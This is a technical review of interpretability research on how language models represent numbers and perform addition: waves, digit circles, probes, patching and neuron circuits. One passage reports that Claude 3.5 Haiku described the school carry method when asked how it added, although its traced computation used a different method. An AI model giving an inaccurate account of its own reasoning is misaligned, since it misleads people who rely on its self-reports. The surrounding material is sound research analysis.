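Kantamneni and Tegmark have some evidence on the order of numbers within a decade. They fitted a line and a wave of period 100 to GPT-J's hidden states for numbers that don't end in 3, then projected the hidden states for 3, 13, 23 and so on into the same space. Each number landed roughly where the wave predicts, with 93 between 89 and 95. On a circle for the tens digit, 93 and 95 would coincide. This favours the wave over the circle, but the fitted space also includes the line, which by itself puts the numbers of a decade in order. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the line and the sine part of the wave overlap, so the test doesn't cleanly separate the line from the wave.

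GPT-J's representations of the numbers from 0 to 360 also jump at 100 along their main direction of variation, and Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model represents three-digit numbers in a different space. A digit code would explain the jump, because a third digit position appears at 100, whereas a line or a set of waves would not. But the jump might only reflect the number's greater length.

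### Waves can be as robust as digits

Levy and Geva suggest that models may prefer digits because digits withstand noise. A single wave of period 100 would withstand less, since neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. But a model that has waves of period 10 and 100 can read them together. If the wave of period 10 shows that the number ends in 9, the only candidates are 9, 19, 29 and so on, which are 36 degrees apart on the wave of period 100. The model can then tolerate an error of up to 18 degrees on either wave, the same as with two circles, one for each digit.

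Feucht and colleagues suggest that the short periods help separate neighbouring numbers. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a shorter account of the same research, gives the example of 17, which is very close to 16 and 18 on the circle of period 100. The wave of period 2 puts 17 on the opposite side from both. Goodfire calls the purpose of the short periods an open question, but an experiment by Feucht and colleagues supports this explanation. When they switched off two neurons that write to the plane of period 2, the model gave less probability to the right answer and more to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

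Sums next to a multiple of ten would again be the most informative cases. In a wave code, a small error turns 29 into 28 or 30. In a digit code, an error of one step on the units circle turns 29 into 28 or 20, because 0 is next to 9 on that circle and the tens digit stays the same.

### Can the value itself be read?

Levy and Geva conclude that they can recover a number's digits but not its value. Their evidence is the low accuracy of earlier linear probes and the failure of their own base-2000 probe, which had to be 200 times as precise as a digit probe. That failure rules out only a code that places numbers on a single finely divided circle, so another kind of probe might still be able to read the number as a whole.

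A line has a similar problem with precision. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's hidden states for the numbers from 0 to 99 and got an R² of 0.997. Even with that fit, the typical error over this range is about 1.6, and rounding to the right number requires an error below 0.5. When they added numbers by adding their positions on the line, fewer than 20 percent of sums below 100 were correct. GPT-J itself got more than 80 percent right, so it must have more exact information than this line provides.

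*Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* showed that a better-suited probe can recover the whole number. Kadlčík, Štefánik and their co-authors worked with the vectors that models look up for the tokens 0 to 999, before the first layer. Their probe gives every candidate number n a score and picks the highest:

score(n) = (W_out s(n)) · (W_in x)

Here x is the token's vector, and W_in reduces it to 100 numbers. The list s(n) contains sines and cosines of n at many fixed frequencies, and W_out converts that list into another 100 numbers. The score is high when the two sets of 100 numbers match. The probe can score 42 even when 42 is held out of training, because the sines and cosines of 42 are known in advance.

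They split the thousand numbers into 20 parts and tested the probe on each part after training it on the others. They tried models from the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 families, and the probe's accuracy was close to perfect in nearly all of them. In the smallest Llama 3 model, which has a billion parameters, the probe misread only 0, 4, 977 and 999. It got nothing right on random vectors or on the real vectors in shuffled order, so its flexibility doesn't explain its accuracy. It also did better than probes based on a linear scale, a logarithmic scale or binary digits.

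The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose number vectors showed little of the wave pattern and on which the sinusoidal probe had low accuracy. In the same study, the model's error rate was 0.05 percent in addition and 0.37 percent in subtraction. A model can therefore be very good at arithmetic without a clear wave pattern in its input vectors, though later layers might still build one.

*Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* extended the test to every layer of six models, again from the Llama, Phi and OLMo families. Štefánik and his co-authors took numbers from ordinary text, including recipes, medical classifications and dated documents, and tested the probes on numbers that did not occur in training. They also designed a stricter probe, in which each of the features it extracts has to follow a single sine wave:

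score(n) = sum over features k of z_k × a_k × sin(f_k n + φ_k)

The probe computes z_k as a weighted sum of the hidden state and learns each wave's amplitude a_k, frequency f_k and phase φ_k. Both the old and the new sinusoidal probes were right more than 80 percent of the time in all but two cases, and more than 90 percent in most. The weak results were mostly in the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer of the smallest Llama model also worked well on the others, so the code changes little from layer to layer.

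Probes trained on numbers in ordinary sentences also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did not work well on ordinary sentences. Levy and Geva trained their probes on numbers standing alone, so we can't assume that the same digit planes would work for numbers in a sentence, such as 375 in a recipe.

These results refute the claim that a number's value can't be read from a model's hidden states. They don't refute the narrower claim that no single line or circle gives the value exactly, because the sinusoidal probes combine many waves. They also don't favour waves over digits. Each code consists mostly of the other, so a sinusoidal probe would work on hidden states made of digit circles, just as a digit probe works on waves. The four probes in the study of input vectors included one for binary digits but none for decimal digits. Replacing the sines and cosines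 in s(n) with the positions of n on three digit circles would have given a direct comparison.

The number of frequencies may be a clue. Štefánik and his co-authors found that the same 63 frequencies were the strongest in the input vectors of eight models, far more than the four in the helix. Jumps at digit boundaries would produce many extra frequencies, as the calculation for the tens circle shows, but so would any other irregularity that the models share.

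### Signs of a rough value

Some evidence suggests that models also have a smoother code for size. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined how newer open models, including gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, represent counts. Early in the network, a probe for the last digit of a count picked a neighbouring digit between 27 and 79 percent of the time. A smooth value code would produce such errors, but so would a noisy units circle, according to the paper. In the second half of the network, these errors became less common and accuracy rose, reaching 33 to 42 percent in the two gpt-oss models and 61 to 85 percent in three others, compared with at most 22 percent for shuffled labels.

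The same paper used a control that most studies of waves lack. If a probe can read a number's approximate value along a line, one can calculate the wave of period 10 from that value, even if the hidden state contains no wave. The paper therefore tested whether its wave probes did better than this calculation. At the last point it examined, the probes could read the wave of period 10 in every model, but they beat the calculation in only two. In the other models, a value code could account for the apparent wave.

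Models' judgements of numbers also reflect both size and digits. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) collected models' ratings of how similar pairs of numbers are and compared them with two measures of distance. One is the difference between the numbers on a logarithmic scale. The other is edit distance, which is how many characters one has to change, insert or delete to turn one number into the other. By edit distance, 375 is as close to 975 as to 376, and 399 and 400 are as far apart as two three-digit numbers can be.

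With the default prompt, numerical distance and edit distance together explained about 73 percent of the variation in the ratings. Numerical distance alone explained about 61 percent, and edit distance alone about 21 percent. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o, where numerical distance explained about 43 percent and edit distance about 36 percent. When the prompt presented the numbers as base 4, edit distance explained more of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings (43 percent) than numerical distance did (30 percent).

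Edit distance treats all digits as equally different, so these ratings can't show whether digits lie on circles. The ratings also come from the models' answers, not their hidden states. A model that compares written digits only when asked for a rating would produce the same pattern as one that stores every number as digits from the start.

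## Does the model use the digits that probes find?

To find out whether Llama 3 8B uses the digits that probes can read, Levy and Geva changed them one at a time during a run. About half of the edits had roughly the intended effect, but few had exactly the intended one. In a later study of three models, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues asked the same question about answers that a model is still computing.

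### Readable but unused

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, because nothing forces a model to erase what later layers don't need. A probe may also learn part of the arithmetic itself. Attention can copy both operands to the "=" token before the model combines them, so a probe trained there to predict the answer's digits could learn to compute them partly from the operands. Or the probe may be reading a related quantity, such as the last digit when it is meant to detect whether a number is even.

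In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained ten-layer transformers to take a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and output the digit at position D when N is written in base B. For example, 375 is written 567 in base 8, so the digit at position 1 (the second from the right) is 6. The textbook method divides N by B^D, rounds down and takes the remainder after division by B. Here 375 / 8 = 46.875, which rounds down to 46, and dividing 46 by 8 leaves a remainder of 6. The models solved 99.83 percent of held-out problems, and a linear probe could read the quotient at the token for D with an R² of 0.96.

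Darade and Thorat tested whether the answer depended on this quotient by replacing what the output positions read from D's token with what they read in another run. If they were reading the quotient there, using a run with a different N or B should have changed the answer, but it never did. When the other run had a different D, the model gave that run's answer 99.84 percent of the time. So the output positions got only the digit position from D's token, although the quotient was also readable there, and was already partly readable before training.

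Outside arithmetic, too, probes can find variables that a model barely uses. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found three readable variables in models trained on nested brackets, but removing the directions of two of them had almost no effect on performance. Models can also use information that probes read poorly. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found positions in middle layers where probes recovered little about the count but patching changed the answer.

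Finding a circle with a probe also does not show that the model calculates with it. Llama 3.1 8B places the months on a circle, and Feucht and colleagues could read that circle at the month's own token throughout the network. But the model answers "What is six months after August?" by adding numbers in base 10, not by turning August half way round the circle. It combines the two inputs at the last token in layer 18, where the probes could not yet reliably find a circle for the resulting month. That circle appeared only in layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

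One way to test whether a model uses the direction a probe has found is to remove it and measure how much the model's performance changes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) credits this method to Elazar and colleagues. Batson, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, prefers patching, which inserts something instead, for estimating what a model has computed, because the rest of the model has to be able to use whatever is inserted. In one of his tests on a Qwen model, he averaged the hidden states of multiplication problems whose answers shared a digit in one position, and inserted the average into other runs. The inserted digit seldom appeared in the answer when he inserted the average at layer 20, but almost always did by layer 24. Answer digits can therefore be readable well before changing them affects the model's output.

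### Turning the 7 of 375 into a 2

Levy and Geva gave Llama the prompt "x + 0 =" with every x from 0 to 999, and edited the hidden state at the token for x. Llama normally answers x, so its answer shows which number it used after the edit. They made the edit in layer 3, an early layer where the probes were already accurate, to change the number before its information moved on to the last token, where the model produces its answer.

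Each edit reversed the part of the hidden state that lay in one digit's plane. This moves a point half a turn around the circle, which should add 5 to the digit modulo 10 and leave the other digits unchanged.

| Digit changed | 375 should become | Exact | Close | Counts as close for 375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 875 | 15% | 47% | 775 to 975 |
| Tens | 325 | 10% | 50% | 315 to 335 |
| Units | 370 | 15% | 50% | 369 to 371 |

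An answer counts as close if it differs from the target by at most the place value of the edited digit. Levy and Geva write "closer" than an error of one in that digit, but on that reading only exact answers could be close when they edit the units digit, and the two figures would be equal. Closeness depends on the answer's value, not on the digit's position on the circle, so 379 instead of 370 doesn't count as close even though 9 and 0 are adjacent on the units circle.

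Levy and Geva compare their exact results with a success rate of 0.1 percent, the chance of hitting the target with a random number from 0 to 999. A more demanding comparison is an edit that replaces the chosen digit with a random one and leaves the other two alone. It would hit the target 10 percent of the time and come close 28 percent of the time. By this standard, the exact results are hardly better than chance, and the evidence that a reversal sends the digit to the right part of the circle comes mainly from the close results. But this comparison is harsh because it assumes that the other two digits survive the edit, which is part of what a digit code predicts.

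Levy and Geva also tried to change the number by moving its representation along a line, with a method adapted from Zhu and colleagues, and got the exact target in fewer than 1 percent of cases. This is weak evidence against a value code. Linear probes usually miss the number by more than 1 percent, so an edit based on them would rarely produce the exact target even if the model did use the line. Levy and Geva don't report how often this edit came close.

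### Why so many edits fail

The results in the table also depend on a very strong edit. Call the part of the hidden state h that lies in the digit's plane its digit part. A plain reversal subtracts it twice, once to remove it and once to put it back pointing the other way. Levy and Geva made the reversed part 19 times as long:

- plain reversal: h − 2 × digit part
- their edit: h − 20 × digit part

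So the edit is ten times as large as a plain reversal. They enlarged it because the model might hold several representations of the number, and a longer digit part could outweigh the others. They searched for the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number, since very large factors made it produce other tokens.

Levy and Geva therefore did not choose the factor to maximise the success rate, which is to their credit. But it takes the hidden state far outside its usual range, where later layers may behave unusually. Llama also rescales the hidden state before each attention and MLP step, so greatly lengthening the tens digit's component makes the hundreds and units components relatively smaller. Levy and Geva do not report results for a plain reversal, which would show how much the model relies on the circle at its normal size, or for an equally large edit in a random plane,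 which would show how much of the effect comes from size alone.

About half of the edits did not bring the model's answer close to the intended one. If the model still answered 375 in those cases, it probably got the number from somewhere else, whereas an answer such as 608 would suggest that the edit had damaged the other digits. Levy and Geva don't separate these outcomes. They think the digit circles do affect the answer, but that there may be secondary representations, or that some information may leave the number's token before layer 3.

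Waves are an obvious candidate for such a secondary representation, and they would explain some of the near misses. Adding 5 to a number moves it half a turn on both the wave of period 10 (the units circle) and the wave of period 2, but the edit changes only the wave of period 10. If the model has a separate wave of period 2, that wave still marks the number as odd after the 5 of 375 has become a 0, and it may shift the answer towards 369 or 371. Similarly, a wave of period 20 could turn 325 into 315 or 335, and both kinds of error count as close.

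A digit code could also fail the test if the directions for different digits overlap. In the earlier example of a state (p + q, q), the probe for p reads along the direction (1, −1), and reversing the state along that direction gives (q, p + q). The probe now reads −p, as intended, but q has changed to p + q. Editing the tens digit could change the units digit in the same way, even if the model stored only digits.

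Feucht and colleagues avoided the first of these problems by moving several waves at once. They used their addition probes at layer 18 to change the sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "What is four months after March?" the sum is 7, so setting the waves to 6 should change the answer from July to June. The model's most likely answer generally changed to the intended one for targets across the whole range, not just those half a turn away. But the researchers had to make the waves ten times their normal size, even when they moved all the relevant ones together. They suggest that these waves alone may not fully override what the rest of the model computes.

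Some indirect evidence also suggests that models use this kind of structure. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* reports that moving a model's number vectors closer to the wave pattern its probe found reduced errors in elementary arithmetic. We would have little reason to expect this improvement if the model didn't use the pattern.

### Four claims about the last digit of 23 × 17

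Levy and Geva's test concerns a number that the model has just read, while Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied answers that the model is about to write. They had GPT-J 6B, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B add and multiply numbers from 0 to 99, kept the problems that each model solved, and examined the hidden state at the final "=" token in five layers. They tested 108 quantities, including the operands, their digits, column sums, carries and the digits of the answer. Each case combines one quantity, model, task and layer with one of three ways of preparing the hidden states.

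Kumar and colleagues use 23 × 17 = 391 as their running example. The last digit of the answer comes from the units partial product, 3 × 7 = 21, which gives the digit 1 and a carry of 2. Someone who finds a circle for this digit with a probe may be making any of four claims, which they test separately.

Kumar and colleagues count a digit as decodable if the average hidden states for problems whose answers end in 0, 1, and so on vary more than they do after shuffling the labels. This test is easier to pass than Levy and Geva's because it doesn't require a probe to identify the digit in new problems. Without any preparation of the hidden states, 89 percent of 1,620 cases were decodable. However, most pairs of quantities shared directions more than chance would predict, so a successful probe for one quantity could be detecting another.

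The next claim is that the digits form a particular shape. Kumar and colleagues fit a line, a circle, a helix and several other curves to the hidden states and compared how well each explained them, penalizing unnecessary flexibility. A ribbon, which is a helix whose radius changes with the value, fit best in 1,208 of 1,457 cases. A torus, which combines two circles of different periods, fit best in 230, and a plain circle in only 4. For the last digit of a product, a ribbon fit best in GPT-J and Llama, and a torus fit best in Pythia.

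Both shapes extend the circle, since each reduces to a plain circle when its extra terms are zero. For instance, a torus with periods 10 and 5 is a units circle plus one of the waves in Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix. The ribbon differs more from a digit circle because its line separates 9 from 0. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the hidden state has begun to turn towards the answer token by the "=" token, a change that the ribbon can describe but the circle can't. They have not tested this suggestion.

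They call a shape "owned" if it belongs to the quantity itself and not to a related one. To test this, they list the related quantities in advance, remove all of those quantities' directions from the hidden states, and fit the shape again. The shape counts as owned if its advantage over a smooth curve without waves grows, and as inherited otherwise. Only 253 of 1,330 cases, or 19 percent, were owned.

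Finally, the model's output must depend on the shape. To test this, Kumar and colleagues replace the part of the hidden state that lies in the shape's directions with its average, and measure how much more this changes the right answer's score than the same edit in random directions does. They require a difference of at least 0.5, which would cut the odds of the right answer by about 40 percent if the other scores stayed fixed. For the last digit of a product, the score fell by an average of 0.78 in GPT-J, 0.40 in Llama and 0.82 in Pythia.

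Only 46 of the 1,330 cases passed all four tests. Kumar and colleagues call this count conservative because a case has to clear every threshold. The cases are not independent, and the 46 come from 26 combinations of model, task, layer and quantity. Most of the failures were on the ownership test and the strict standard for naming a shape, and failing either one does not mean that the model does not use the quantity. Inherited shapes affected the output about as often as owned shapes did, in 42 percent of cases compared with 41 percent.

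### What "inherited" means for a digit

None of the 129 cases for answer digits or the 88 for carries was owned. For the last digit of a product, this result follows almost entirely from the method, so it is only weak evidence against separate digits.

A product ends in 1 when its units partial product is 1, 21 or 81, so the average hidden state for answers that end in 1 is a weighted average of the hidden states for those three partial products. The same is true of the other nine digits, so the directions that distinguish the last digits are combinations of the directions that distinguish the partial products. Removing the partial product's directions also removes the digit's, so the verdict must be "inherited". Kumar and colleagues say they expect this outcome, and they found it in all 30 cases for the last digit of a product.

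The test would give the same result for a model that stored only digits. Suppose a model represents the 1 and the carried 2 of 21 in two separate planes and has no representation of 21 as a whole. The averages for the different partial products would still vary in both planes, so removing the directions in which they vary would delete the circle for the 1. We would then wrongly attribute the digit's circle to the partial product.

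The outcome was less predictable for the tens digit of a sum, because that digit depends on both the tens column sum and the carry. A code for the tens digit that was more than a mixture of the listed quantities could have survived the removal. The rule is still strict, because a shape counts as inherited if the removal weakens its advantage at all, even when it remains the best fit.

The operands' digits are more like the ones Levy and Geva studied, although here the model has already moved them to the "=" token. The related quantity for an operand's digit is the whole operand, so the argument about averages applies again, yet 33 of 298 cases were owned. The removal covers only directions that passed the decodability test, which may be why it sometimes leaves part of a digit's shape behind.

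The related quantities for a whole operand are its two digits. If the model represented 23 by adding a code for the 2 to a code for the 3, the operand's shape should count as inherited, and it did in 99 of 124 cases. This fits a digit code but doesn't favour it over waves, because the ten averages for the tens digit spread around the whole plane of the wave of period 100. Removing the tens digit's directions therefore removes that wave too. In the other 25 cases, the two digits did not account for the operand's shape, which suggests that the models represent something about the number beyond its separate digits.

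Column sums did better than the digits of the answer: 30 of 151 cases were owned. In GPT-J at layer 20, the sum of the two tens digits passed all four tests. Removing the directions of the two digits eliminated 70 percent of the variation in the column sum's part of the hidden state, but the ribbon's advantage over a smooth curve nearly doubled. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the ribbon's directions with their average, GPT-J's addition accuracy fell by 35.5 percentage points. They conclude that the model's output depends on a code for the column sum that the two digits don't account for.

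## Does the model add each column separately?

GPT-J's code for the tens column sum suggests that the model handles that column separately. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for column-by-column addition in individual neurons and concluded that language models have a digit-position circuit for each digit of the answer. Each circuit is a group of MLP neurons that affects the units, the tens or the hundreds and leaves the other digits mostly unchanged. Other researchers describe the neurons behind addition as a collection of simple rules, as a rough sum combined with an exact last digit, or as a set of waves. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) lists both rule-based and digit-based accounts and says there is still no unified one.

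### Selecting neurons by column

Baeumel and colleagues studied Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, which all read and write a three-digit number as one token. They also tested a Gemma model that works with single digits. For each operation, they generated 1,000 problems with three-digit operands and answers and no carries, and put a solved example before each, as in "157 + 431 = 588; 347 + 231 =". They recorded neuron activations at the last token, in the layers after attention has brought in the operands. In Llama 3 8B, these start at layer 15 or 16.

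To find neurons that respond to the units column, they grouped the problems by their two units digits. For example, 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 belong together because both have 7 + 1 in that column. They then gave each neuron a Fisher score, which compares how much its activation differs between groups with how much it varies within them:

F = sum over groups c of n_c (μ_c − μ)² / sum over groups c of n_c σ_c²

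Here n_c is the number of problems in a group, μ_c and σ_c² are the mean and variance of the neuron's activation in that group, and μ is its mean over all problems. The tens and hundreds columns work the same way.

A neuron unaffected by the units digits would score about 0.06 by chance, given 1,000 problems and the 55 pairs of digits that add up without a carry. If a neuron's score is F, the column explains F / (1 + F) of its variation. Baeumel and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.4 to 1.0 and report the best one for each circuit. For addition in Llama 3 8B, these were 0.6 for the units, 0.5 for the tens and 0.9 for the hundreds. A neuron can therefore be included in the tens circuit when the tens digits explain only a third of its variation.

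### Turning 578 into 573

Baeumel and colleagues tested the circuits by patching. They ran the model on 261 + 512, which equals 773, saved the activations of the units neurons, and inserted them into a run on 347 + 231, which equals 578. The model answered 573, with the last digit of 773 and the first two digits of 578.

They repeated this on 200 pairs of problems for each operation. The table shows how the average probability of each kind of answer changed for addition in Llama 3 8B, in percentage points. The last column follows from the others, because all the changes must add up to zero.

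| Neurons patched | Original answer | Intended answer | Other combinations of the two answers' digits | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | −78.9 | +30.9 | +18.2 | +29.8 |
| Tens | −57.3 | +22.8 | +8.4 | +26.1 |
| Hundreds | −77.0 | +45.6 | +6.7 | +24.8 |

In all three rows, the intended answer gained more probability than any other single combination of digits from the two right answers. After the hundreds patch, its probability rose from 0.2 to 45.8 percent. However, much of the probability went to answers outside these combinations. With the units patch, such answers gained almost as much as the intended one. The patches therefore disturb the computation as well as replacing a digit.

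The next table shows how often the model's top answer changed from the original to the intended one.

| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
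| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

The patches were least successful in Llama 3 70B, but also more precise. The original answer lost only 29 to 41 points, but 62 to 72 percent of that loss went to the intended answer, compared with 39 to 59 percent in the 8B model. The larger model may store the original digits in more places that the patch doesn't reach.

### How separate are the three circuits?

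The three addition circuits together include 60.3 percent of the MLP neurons in each layer of Llama 3 8B that Baeumel and colleagues examined, or about 8,600 out of 14,336. That is a lot of neurons for a specialised circuit. The three patches act as controls for one another, since each mainly changes its own digit. But Baeumel and colleagues don't report patching equally large random sets of neurons, which would show how much of the disturbance comes from patch size alone.

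They also argue that the circuits are separate because fewer than 2 percent of their neurons overlap at thresholds of 0.7 and above. The low overlap follows partly from how the score is calculated. The digits in different columns vary independently in these problems, so the shares of a neuron's variation that the columns explain can't add up to more than about 100 percent. At a threshold of 1.0, each column has to explain at least half, so almost no neuron can belong to two circuits. At 0.7, two columns would have to explain at least 82 percent together for a neuron to belong to both circuits. The units and tens circuits that they patched have lower thresholds, where more overlap is possible.

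Using only problems without carries also makes the columns more likely to appear independent. In these problems, each digit of the answer depends only on the two digits above it, so a model doesn't need to combine columns. A neuron that detects whether the units column has reached 10 would give the same output for every problem, and would be unlikely to score highly for any column. Only about a third of additions with three-digit operands and answers involve no carry. The experiment therefore shows that models can process the columns separately when there are no carries, but not that they do so in general.

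The main test also doesn't establish that the selected neurons do the adding. Both problems in each pair have the same first operand, as in 347 + 231 = 578 and 347 + 512 = 859. The intended answer after a units patch is 579. If the patched neurons only passed on the last digit of the second operand, later layers would add 7 + 2 and also get 579. Pairs in which both operands differ, like the original example of 573, could distinguish between these explanations.

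### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, also studied neurons in Llama 3 8B and 70B, along with Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J, but reached a different conclusion. They think the models use a "bag of heuristics", many simple rules that each favour some answers, rather than memorised answers or a general method such as column addition. In 226 − 68 = 158, for example, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. Other neurons respond to other properties of the problem, and 158 gets the highest score because many of these neurons raise it.

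To find the neurons that most affect the answer, they patched in each neuron's activation from another problem and measured how much the probabilities of the two problems' answers changed. In Llama 3 8B, they then kept the 200 most important neurons in each middle and late layer, about 1.5 percent of the total, and replaced the activations of the other neurons in those layers with their averages. The neurons they kept were nearly enough to produce the right answers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) similarly reports that 100 to 500 neurons per layer, chosen from those important in symbolic sums, word problems and computer code alike, are nearly sufficient for addition and subtraction.

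Nikankin and colleagues then compared each of the 200 neurons per layer with a list of possible rules. The rules include ranges, remainders and digit patterns, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place. For a rule that covers k problems, they took the k problems that activated a neuron most strongly and counted a match if at least 60 percent fit the rule. They found that 91 percent of the neurons matched at least one rule. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that fit the rule fell from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points, more than it fell on other problems.

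A few hundred neurons are enough to do the sum, but a digit-position circuit can contain thousands. This may be because the selection methods differ. A Fisher score measures what a neuron responds to, not whether it affects the answer, so many of the 8,600 neurons may respond to the digits without contributing much. But stricter thresholds, which leave smaller circuits, worked less well for the units and tens, so the lower-scoring neurons seem to have had some effect.

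When Baeumel and colleagues replaced the units neurons, the patch also had to outweigh the neurons outside it, which still favoured the original digit. In Nikankin and colleagues' experiment, the remaining neurons no longer favoured any particular answer, because the researchers had set them to their averages. Patching only the units neurons that are also among Nikankin and colleagues' top 200 would show whether a small group can control a digit.

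The two methods also give different results for how much addition and subtraction have in common. Among the 100 neurons with the highest Fisher scores in each layer of Llama 3 8B, the two operations share 19 percent for the units, 9.2 percent for the tens and 19.8 percent for the hundreds. Baeumel and colleagues call the circuits largely distinct, although chance would give an overlap of only 0.7 percent. When Nikankin and colleagues' lists for two operations are combined, 54 percent of the neurons appear in both lists, on average across pairs of operations, which is about 70 percent of each list if the lists are the same length. The neurons that matter most may therefore serve several operations, even if those most sensitive to particular digits do not.

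The figure for the tens may also be too low. In layer 16, addition and subtraction share 4 tens neurons among the top 50 and still only 4 among the top 1,000, where about 70 would be expected by chance. One explanation is that the lists contained far fewer neurons than the number used to calculate the percentages.

### A rough sum and an exact last digit

Baeumel and colleagues contrast their circuits with the two parallel paths that Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues approximated the model's MLP layers with a large set of features, which are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced how the features lead from the operands to the answer. For 36 + 59, one path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5". The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the paths together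 give the right answer without a separate step for the carry.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got 95, it described the school method, including the carried 1. They had traced a different method inside the model, so a model's explanation of its arithmetic is poor evidence of how it adds. They also tested the exact path in a text where the model had to predict the year 1995. Replacing the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. Since only the last digit changed, the result is equally consistent with a circuit that adds only the units column.

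In one account the tens digit comes from its own column, and in the other it comes from the rough sum. Patching the units neurons could distinguish the two. For example, the units neurons from 341 + 510 = 851 could be patched into 341 + 238 = 579, so that the last digit changes from 9 to 1. If the columns are separate, the answer should be 571. If the tens digit comes from a rough sum near 579, the answer should be 581, which is much closer to 579 than 571 is.

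Baeumel and colleagues' results would count 581 under "anything else", since it is neither the intended answer nor another combination of digits from 579 and 851. That category gained almost 30 points after the units patch. Breaking down those answers would show whether they tend to lie close to the original sum. Some evidence already favours the view that Llama 3 8B adds each column separately. When the inserted units digit came from a sum with a carry, the answer with the original tens digit still gained the most.

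The two-path account may also be closer to a digit account than it appears, because some of Haiku's important features respond to operands or sums that begin with particular digits, such as numbers in the nineties. In two-digit numbers, these features detect the tens digit. The evidence from Haiku comes mainly from numbers below 100, so it doesn't show how the model would handle three columns.

### Neurons that add in waves

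Feucht and colleagues searched for a small set of directions in the hidden state in which patching changes the model's sum as expected, then selected neurons whose output vectors point strongly in those directions. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, they found 28 such neurons, or 0.2 percent of the layer. Setting these to zero reduced accuracy on additions of numbers up to 100 from 95 to 24 percent. Setting all the other neurons in the layer to zero reduced it only to 86 percent.

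Of Llama's 28 addition neurons, 16 are also important for questions about months, 15 for weekdays and 25 for hours. Feucht and colleagues group the neurons by period, using the same six periods, from 2 to 100, that their probes recovered. A neuron's activation repeats with its group's period as the sum grows, and its output vector lies largely in the plane of the wave with the same period.

The neurons in a group produce the angle of the sum together, so no single neuron has to represent the answer. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22. The output vectors of the period-10 neurons, each scaled by its activation, add up to an arrow that points to 2 on the circle, at 72 degrees. Those of the period-5 neurons add up to an arrow that points to 2 on their own circle, at 144 degrees.

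Llama's neurons can combine the two numbers being added because each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the hidden state. For example, in one neuron used for questions about hours, one factor is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other is active when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. The neuron responds strongly only when both conditions hold. This is more direct evidence of adding than a patch that replaces a digit, because it shows how the model combines information about the two numbers.

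Much of the difference between grouping neurons by period and grouping them by column is in how the neurons are described. Neurons with periods of 2, 5 and 10 follow the units digit, so they would belong to a units circuit. On sums without carries, a neuron with a period of 50 or 100 would usually look like a tens neuron, because the units digit has little effect on it.

Sums with carries would distinguish a neuron that adds only the tens column from one with period 100. Both 21 + 11 = 32 and 27 + 15 = 42 have 2 + 1 in the tens column, so the first neuron should respond equally to both sums, while the second should respond differently because the answers differ.

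The sizes of the circuits are harder to reconcile. If 28 neurons provide most of layer 18's contribution to the sum, the thousands of others there that respond to digits can't be essential. But Feucht and colleagues left the other layers intact, and their sums never exceeded 200. When they kept only the 28 neurons, the remaining errors were mostly on problems with two large operands, so they suspect that they missed neurons with longer periods. Three-digit sums need such neurons, or another source of information about size, because the patterns for all six periods repeat after 100.

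### One neuron, several descriptions

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the rules Nikankin and colleagues found may be parts of digit-position circuits. In each layer from 15 to 24, they looked at the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each column. In the hundreds circuit, they found a neuron that is active for results from 900 to 999. Nikankin and colleagues would call it a range neuron, but it could just as well detect a 9 in the hundreds place. Similarly, a neuron that is active for even results belongs to the units circuit, follows a rule about remainders and matches a wave of period 2.

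| Neuron is active for | As a rule | As a digit code | As one of the six waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even results | Remainder | Units | Period 2 |
| Results ending in 6 | Digit pattern | Units | Period 10, sharpened by 2 and 5 |
| Results from 900 to 999 | Range | Hundreds | None |
| Results from 150 to 180 | Range | Hundreds and tens together | None |
| Numbers with 1 in the hundreds and 2 in the units | Digit pattern | Hundreds and units together | None |

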